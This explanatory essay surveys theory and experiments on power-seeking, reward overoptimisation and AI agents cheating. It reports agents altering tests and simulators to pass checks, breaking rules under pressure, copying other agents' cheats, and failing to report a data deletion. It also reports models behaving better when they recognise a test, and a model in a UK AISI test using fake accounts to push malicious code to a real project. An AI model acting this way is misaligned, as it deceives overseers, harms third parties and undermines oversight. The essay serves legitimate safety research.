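The thesis of instrumental convergence is that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this for optimal policies in Markov decision processes (MDPs). Since real agents are not optimal, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, asked how much of the result holds without assuming optimality.

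The argument starts with an example from the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it at once. If it goes right, it can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, cherry and apple. A maximiser dies in the two where death is worth 10 and survives in the other four.

A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 has a similar tendency to survive. When death is worth 0, it always survives. In the other four cases it survives half the time, so it is never more likely to die than to survive. Its average survival rate is two-thirds, the same as the maximiser's. An agent that ignored the values and picked an outcome at random would also survive two-thirds of the time.

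What drives the tendency is that survival leads to more outcomes than death does. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to a set $B$ if, whenever its settings make it favour $A$, some rearrangement of those settings makes it favour $B$. The settings here are the values of the three outcomes. Let $f(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the rule picks an outcome in $A$ under settings $\theta$. Suppose that every arrangement favouring $A$ can be turned into $n$ arrangements favouring $B$, with no duplicates. Among all the rearrangements $\theta'$ of any given settings, it then follows that

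$$\#\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')>f(A\mid\theta')\}\ \ge\ n\cdot\#\{\theta': f(B\mid\theta')<f(A\mid\theta')\}$$

In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2. In a rich environment, an agent that stays active can reach far more outcomes than one that doesn't, so $n$ may be very large. Turner and Tadepalli prove that many ways of choosing among outcomes are retargetable, including satisficing, which means settling for an outcome that is good enough. They count an agent as seeking power when it moves to states from which it could do well on a wide range of goals. So satisficing doesn't by itself remove the tendency to seek power.

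A planner's limits may protect people if they are severe enough. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps and collects treasure. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, cannot learn to leave the first room, so no change in the reward can send it anywhere else. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better, and designers can probably redirect it by changing how much each kind of treasure is worth. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable in general. On this account, an agent is harmless if it cannot find any route to power, but once it can find a rough one, its remaining flaws do not make it any safer.

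Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge some of the theorem's gaps. They do not see how to apply it to POMDPs with infinitely many states, for example. More basically, the theorem counts rearrangements of rewards, and developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Most possible reward functions could favour seizing power even if few of the ones developers use do so. Staying alive in Pac-Man also takes nothing away from anyone else.

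In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that instrumental convergence is weak even if an agent's desires are random. Gallow finds that an ideally rational superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its present desires and that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources. The biases may also be slight, since an option counts as favoured if the agent's probability of choosing it from $n$ options is above $1/n$.

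Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few people try to become billionaires, because it takes a lot of time and they would probably fail. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to acquire computers.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire power with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, which by assumption nobody knows. This answer is fair when the desires are random, but less convincing for an agent that developers have trained to run a company for years, since money and computing power would help it with most of what it does.

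Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, likewise concludes that no leading defence of instrumental convergence supports a version strong enough for the argument that AI will disempower humanity. These objections leave open whether a particular AI system would seek power, but they mean that counting possible goals cannot settle the question, which depends on what training produces.

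### A theorem about perfect maximisers

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before it is safe to maximise. They suppose that designers have a true reward function $r^*$, which gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1, but that the agent receives a proxy $\hat r$ instead. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both functions score only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about.

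Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance. An agent may know nothing about either its environment or the designers' preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. $V_0$ is the best average true reward such an uninformed policy can achieve.

Alternatively, an agent may know its environment perfectly but maximise a reward function that has nothing to do with what people want. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Let $\bar V$ be the average true reward for the best such function, and $\bar\sigma$ the standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues consider situations where $\bar V$ is far below $V_0$. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$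 and $V_0$.

This notion of catastrophe is broader than the everyday one. If the threshold is close to $V_0$, an agent counts as catastrophic when it does slightly worse on average than a robot that does nothing.

Theorem 1 gives the minimum information that the proxy must carry about the true reward function if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

$$\mathbb I(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)}\;d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

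The left side is the mutual information in bits, which is a lower bound on the length of a fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy. On the right, $p_{\mathrm{att}}(o)$ is the attainability of outcome $o$, meaning the chance that a fully informed agent could bring $o$ about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The formula uses the highest attainability of any outcome. $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ stands for a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and the KL divergence measures how different the two coins are.

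Suppose that the threshold is 0.5, the baseline $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and the highest attainability is $10^{-6}$. The divergence is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01}+0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99}\approx2.33$$

Dividing by $10^{-6}$ gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified version shows where this number comes from. Suppose every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only 1% are safe. The outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designers don't know which when they write the proxy. The agent will then choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. For this choice to be safe half the time, the designers need good rankings across all million groups, and raising the chance that a group's top-ranked outcome is safe from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group.

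That total is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. If a person's choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, 2.3 million choices could in principle be enough, and a large company could collect that many. With an attainability of $10^{-12}$, however, designers would need 2.3 trillion choices. Marklund and colleagues expect enormous requirements for an AI system that maintains software, because each outcome is an entire history of requests, data and logs. They suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that designers might need millions or billions of such outcomes as alternatives.

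The theorem assumes a planner that maximises exactly, and hardness results show that no feasible algorithm can do this for rich environments in general. The theorem therefore does not establish that a limited planner would cause a catastrophe.

It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning that a blackout in one city is bad would provide no information about whether a blackout in the next is bad. Real preferences are far more regular, and AI systems learn a great deal about them from human writing. Finally, it assumes that what people want is independent of what the agent can achieve.

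Theorem 2 allows some generalisation by grouping outcomes into cells. An agent that learns the reward of one outcome knows the reward of every outcome in that cell but learns nothing about other cells. The bound then depends on the attainability of whole cells. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may change little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But suppose that each cell contains a million outcomes and that each outcome is attainable with probability $10^{-6}$, independently of the others. If the agent can reliably produce any attainable outcome, it can reach a given cell 63% of the time, and the requirement falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how preferences and opportunities are arranged, which the theorem does not specify.

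Marklund and colleagues' example of an energy company is more relevant to limited planners than the theorem is. The company rewards a coding agent for reducing power cuts and passing simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Small power cuts become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Neither change requires an extraordinary search, and AI systems have already tampered with tests in experiments. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix a fault like this once they know about it, but worry that there are too many possible faults to list in advance.

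### How much pressure is too much

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result about restrained agents, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from a base distribution $P_0$, spread evenly over the best uninformed policies, and pays a penalty for moving away from it. If $\hat f(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$, the agent chooses it with probability

$$\hat P_\lambda(\pi)\ \propto\ P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda\hat f(\pi)}$$

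A larger $\lambda$ means more optimisation pressure. At $\lambda=0$ the agent just follows the base distribution.

Theorem 3 assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and that some of the best uninformed policies may turn out better than others. Under these assumptions, however little information the designers can convey, some proxy and some positive level of pressure give a better average result than any uninformed policy. To prove this, Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy by adding random noise to a faint copy of the true reward. They show that as the pressure $\lambda$ rises from zero, the true value at first grows at a rate proportional to how much the base policies differ in quality, so a small enough amount of pressure helps.

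This shows that some level of optimisation pressure is beneficial with a suitable proxy, but not where that level lies, how much designers would gain or whether their existing proxy is suitable.

An example with three plans shows why the level may be hard to find. An ordinary plan has a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 0, a better plan has 1 and 1, and a disastrous plan has 10 and −100. The base distribution gives the first two plans almost exactly half the probability each, and the disastrous plan is very rare. The table shows the average true value when the same formula is applied to this uneven base distribution.

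| Pressure $\lambda$ | Disastrous plan has base probability $10^{-6}$ | Disastrous plan has base probability $10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 1 | −0.45 | 0.73 |
| 2 | −99 | 0.87 |
| 3 | −100 | −50 |

The two cases look almost the same at a pressure of 0.6, but at 2 one is close to the best possible result and the other is a disaster. To choose the right pressure, designers would have to know the rarity of a plan they have probably never seen. This planner can also concentrate on a rare plan far faster than one that picks the best of a fixed number of random samples. Limits on search help here only if they keep the pressure low enough.

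Neth considers a strategy called "chill optimization", in which designers let a system maximise a proxy until things start to get worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. This is sensible if the decline is gradual and visible. But in the right-hand column of the table, results keep improving up to a pressure of 2, where the agent chooses the disastrous plan only about once in 8,600 decisions. At a pressure of 3, it chooses that plan half the time. Designers who tested 1,000 decisions at a pressure of 2 would probably see nothing wrong. Neth adds that harm may be delayed or have other causes, and that the strategy fails if the AI system resists being switched off.

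In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) reject the idea that imperfect training makes systems safer. No trained model fully achieves its training objective, because neural networks have limited capacity, training data are finite and developers stop training before it reaches the optimum. Maier and colleagues regard these shortcomings as further ways for a system's behaviour to depart from what developers wanted, even though they might seem to keep it away from extreme solutions. For instance, a model that learns to recognise insects partly by the leaves behind them may fail when the background changes.

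They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will cause failure. This is a reasonable case for caution. Their suggestion that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimisation is harder to support. If a proxy's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimising harder can keep improving the result. Nobody has established which kind of error is typical of advanced AI systems.

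### What a model of extinction would have to contain

Some people think the danger extends to human extinction. Kovarik and colleagues state this idea as Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that pursuing almost any specified goal to the extreme would wipe out humanity. They call this the weak version because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. The dispute about limited planners is over a quantitative version, which would also estimate how much optimisation is enough to cause extinction.

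Kovarik and colleagues do not try to decide whether the law is true. They ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test a common argument for it, and they derive a condition from each step:

- People cannot specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as happiness and harm are hard to define in physical terms. The model must therefore build these things out of simpler parts. A game with two buttons labelled "help" and "harm" would not be informative.
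- A flawed goal gives an agent reason to take the world apart for resources. The model must therefore let the agent alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Enough disruption would kill everyone, so the model must include outcomes that represent human extinction. A racing game in which a boat can crash doesn't qualify.
- A powerful agent can get round restrictions. The model must therefore include at least one way to do so, such as other agents that it can influence, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are physically part of its environment, or facts that its designers don't know.

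The model must also be a serious attempt to represent reality. For a rigorous proof, experts must be able to find strategies in the model and show that they are nearly optimal. They can do this for small MDPs and some forms of poker, but those models leave out most of what the argument is about. Nobody can do it for the real world, which includes everything the argument covers.

The hardness of planning therefore hinders both sides of the argument. A world rich enough to test the argument is probably too complex for anyone to work out what a nearly perfect optimiser would do there. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to establish whether AI poses an extinction risk. Testing the full claim by experiment might require building the very systems that people are worried about.

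They are more hopeful about splitting the problem into smaller questions that simpler models can answer. An environment that nobody can solve may still be useful for experiments. This matters especially for limited planners, because researchers can run one and see which plans it finds without knowing the best plan.

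## What experiments with AI systems show

Researchers have tested many limited planners in settings where they can measure both the proxy and the true objective. None of these planners is optimal, so the experiments provide direct evidence on whether an imperfect search stays within the ordinary range. Most of the experiments involve small tasks and mild harms.

### How the true score rises and then falls

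In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when a language model optimises a flawed reward model increasingly hard. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true objective. They trained smaller reward models as proxies, using 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by keeping the highest-scoring of $n$ answers or by reinforcement learning.

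With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. These formulas fit the true score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy, among other things. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from searches with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

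Blind sampling and guided search behave very differently under these formulas. Suppose the true score peaks at the best of 1,000 answers. By the best-of-$n$ formula, the score returns to its starting level at four times the divergence of the peak, which would require taking the best of about 50 billion answers. In reinforcement learning, the score returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. However, each step of reinforcement learning builds on the one before, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If that continued, a training run only 2.7 times as long as the one that reaches the peak would undo the whole gain. Both figures extrapolate the formulas a long way, but the contrast is large enough that it would remain despite some error.

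More optimisation would have kept helping if the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of the true score, so at least one of those conditions must have failed.

One result goes against the idea that more capable systems exploit a proxy more. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but the two models' true scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gaps between their proxy and true scores were almost the same. Penalising divergence helped no more than stopping early would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

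Some developers skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the over-optimisation formula from reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, and correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation.

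Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy with divergence $K$, measured with natural logarithms, and $M$ comparisons to learn from can gain at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

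where $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The data matter because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the designers know nothing about the rest. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. More search beyond that limit cannot help and may do harm.

Aouad and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective and proxies with up to 4 billion parameters. They picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The highest true score that each proxy allowed grew about as slowly as predicted, and this roughly held even when random noise had reversed a third of the preference labels. Designers should therefore match the strength of the search to the quality of the proxy. A limited planner is safe from over-optimisation only if its limits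 happen to be tight enough for its proxy.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

The curves for reward models are smooth, so designers who watched the true score could stop near the peak. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found more abrupt changes. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated environments and trained agents whose neural networks differed in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

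| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell through an abrupt switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| River shooting game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controls cars joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the other drivers slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there.

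Stopping one car can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 100 km/h, or at 90 if they make room for one more. If the extra car merges, all 21 travel at 90. If it stops instead, its passengers never get home, but the average speed of the 21 cars is about 95.

These agents were small programs and clearly not optimal planners, so the result is good evidence that an agent can find a plan that ruins the true objective without finding the best plan. The result also supports part of the opposing claim, because the smallest networks were too weak to find the trick. Their limits protected the designers up to a threshold, but the smaller networks' behaviour did not reveal that threshold.

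Training time and precision of control mattered as well as network size. In the river game, one proxy did no damage when the network was made larger but did damage when training was longer. In the traffic simulator, agents with finer control of their acceleration earned about the same proxy reward and less true reward. Pan and colleagues also report that proxy and true reward were strongly correlated in most of their cases, so a good correlation in ordinary conditions offered little protection.

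Four of the nine proxies caused no fall in true reward as networks grew. When the proxy in the river game rewarded survival without shooting, larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they earned more true reward as well. The researchers chose the flaws, so the share of proxies that failed doesn't measure how often real ones would fail.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The agents in the traffic experiment failed in a consistent way. Language models often fail differently on each attempt, which looks more like an accident than the pursuit of a wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the models' error is consistent and how much varies between attempts.

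Suppose that a delivery robot should deliver 12 parcels a day. A steady robot delivers 10 every day. An erratic one delivers 10 on half its days and 14 on the others. Both have an average squared error of 4. The steady robot's error is all bias, meaning the distance between its average result and the target. The erratic robot's error is all variance, the scatter around its own average. In general,

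$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}\qquad\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Error-incoherence is 0 for the steady robot and 1 for the erratic one. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a similar split based on KL divergence.

The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering science and general-knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. Each model usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

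Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared a model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent. By contrast, raising the models' reasoning budgets made most of them slightly more consistent.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds, and on easy questions their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, however, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

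Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. This is suggestive, but the networks were trained only to copy single steps and got no reward for reaching the lowest point, whereas developers now train agents on the results of whole tasks.

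Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would support the view that limited planners will fall short of extreme solutions, because a scheme with many steps fails if the agent strays from the plan. Variance also tends to build up when an agent cannot undo its actions. In one experiment, averaging the answers from 32 attempts removed nearly all the variance, but an agent acting in the world usually cannot repeat an action and average the results.

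The trouble is that error-incoherence is a ratio, and the danger depends on absolute rates. The figures below are invented to show the difference.

| Situation | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, ordinary tasks | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Newer model, ordinary tasks | 0.02 | 0.08 | 80% |
| Newer model, much harder tasks | 0.16 | 0.64 | 80% |

Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80% in both rows for the newer model. Consistent error, however, falls to a fifth of its old level in one row and rises by more than half in the other.

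The measure can also count a deliberate plan as inconsistency. Suppose an agent carries out a harmful scheme in a share $p$ of its runs and behaves perfectly in the rest. If harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0, the error is $p$, the squared bias is $p^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Error-incoherence is therefore $1-p$. A scheme that appears in one run in a hundred is rated 99% incoherent, even if the agent pursues it skilfully.

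In the software tasks, the target was to pass every unit test, a small automatic check on a piece of code. An agent that passed them all by cheating would have had no error of either kind. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no serious flaw in the objective, but they worry that with a badly specified one, bias would come to dominate as models improve. The study gives good reason to expect erratic failures on long, hard tasks, but it doesn't show what a capable agent does with a flawed proxy.

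### When honest success is impossible

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, deliberately gave agents a flawed proxy. They took programming tasks from two established collections and altered the unit tests to contradict the written instructions. They told every agent to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone. A program that follows the instructions cannot pass the tests, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate.

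OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects when one expected result in the tests was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short programming puzzles with one wrong expected result.

Like the print shop whose deadlines no schedule can meet, these tasks have no legitimate solution. An agent that keeps trying until something passes can only stop by cheating or by running out of attempts. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks from 33% to 38%. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate on those tasks fell from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. So much of the cheating, at least by the OpenAI models, came from a set-up that left no acceptable way to give up.

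Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks than on those of harder ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a large program even to cheat in it. If so, difficulty can hinder cheating as well as honest work, which supports the view that planners' limits keep them from causing harm.

The cheating rates on impossible tasks do not measure how often agents cheat when honest work would succeed. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) examined conflicts between a goal and a rule, some of which also had no honest solution. For example, an agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without booking a flight, but the fastest train arrives five hours late. The right answer is to explain that no permitted journey would arrive on time.

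| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goals achieved, low pressure | Goals achieved, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 32% | 13% | 9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% |

GPT-4o broke more rules under pressure and achieved more of its goals, including goals it reached by breaking a rule. Jiang and Tang argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because capable models produce more elaborate excuses. Their table supports this only in part. Rule-following fell the most in Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but even under pressure they followed more of the rules than the weaker models did without pressure. The models are now old, the consequences existed only as text, and GPT-4o, one of the models tested, graded the excuses.

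In the experiments above, each agent had to find its own way to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, let agents see one another's work. In 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Cheating also carried over to new problems, at a rate of 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

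This matters for arguments about the difficulty of search. If one attempt in a thousand finds a shortcut, an agent working alone will seldom find it. In a group of a thousand agents that share their work, one will probably find it and the others can copy it. Limiting each agent's search therefore protects people much less than applying the same limit to the whole group. Vaid studied cheats that pass an automated check, but more elaborate schemes may be harder to copy.

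### Whether capability or training decides how often agents cheat

In 2025, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Newer results look quite different. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for which it ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which they cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case, in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

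The table combines rates from Gray Swan and Faisal with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
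| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models cheat least, so cheating does not simply rise with capability. Training is the obvious explanation, since developers have worked hard to remove this behaviour, but the tracker's data cannot prove it. A stronger model may also need shortcuts less, as the print shop's better scheduler did.

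Varying the instructions provides cleaner evidence, because it leaves the model unchanged. Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of their instructions on the contradictory programming puzzles. With a loose version, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them. With the strictest, which told it to stop and report any faulty test, it cheated on 1%, although it was just as able to cheat. The wording made no significant difference to how well models did on the original, solvable puzzles.

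Instructions work less well in other experiments. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises. Without special instructions, 37% of the successful runs involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Rules and warnings lowered the cheating rate from 33% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more under at least one of the warnings. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in separate tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), all five leading models cheated on cyber tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

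Low rates may also be partly due to models recognising that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

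peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one environment. They do show that a rate such as 4.1% belongs to a particular set of tests. On another benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although Gray Swan gives the two models the same rate.

Together, the studies suggest that capability largely determines which shortcuts an agent can find, while training and circumstances strongly influence whether it uses them. These results fit neither side of the dispute well. Agents far from optimal do exploit their proxies, sometimes most of the time, so computational limits have not prevented cheating. But greater capability has not made cheating inevitable either.

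### An extreme plan in a real test

Most of these cheats did no lasting damage. Agents went much further in a July 2026 test by AISI, in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test was run 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet.

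Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that nine of those runs involved its Claude Mythos 5 model, out of 43 that the model attempted. One of the other 79 runs was of this kind. AISI (2026) writes that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

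The agent that chose this extreme plan was a limited planner, and the plan failed. The incident is therefore direct evidence against the claim that an agent must search almost perfectly before it chooses plans outside the ordinary range. It also shows how people can provide protection, since a person refused the code and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

However, the AISI test provides little evidence of how often the same model would attack someone while booking freight or correcting a spreadsheet. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and switched off some safety filters, and the task was to break into a network. Attacks are ordinary behaviour in such an exercise, so the base distribution already contained many of them. Only the choice of target was abnormal.

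The agent may also have misunderstood its situation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A simple mistake about what was real therefore cannot explain all of the behaviour. Results were similar for models from other developers.

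XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested.

The nine runs also show that a ratio of error types can hide goal-directed behaviour. If we count each run as either an attack on outsiders or no attack, Mythos 5 attacked in 21% of its runs, so the measure from *The Hot Mess of AI* would classify 79% of its error as variance. Yet the attack with the fake accounts was a sustained effort towards a goal.

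Such events are rare across Anthropic's records. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, not including AISI's tests, and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. All four occurred in cybersecurity tests where Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. Most of the transcripts offered no opportunity for a break-in, so the rate of four in 481 million doesn't measure how likely an agent is to take such an opportunity. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and these included three of the four cases. That is a rate of roughly one in 47,000, compared with about one in five for Mythos 5 in AISI's test.
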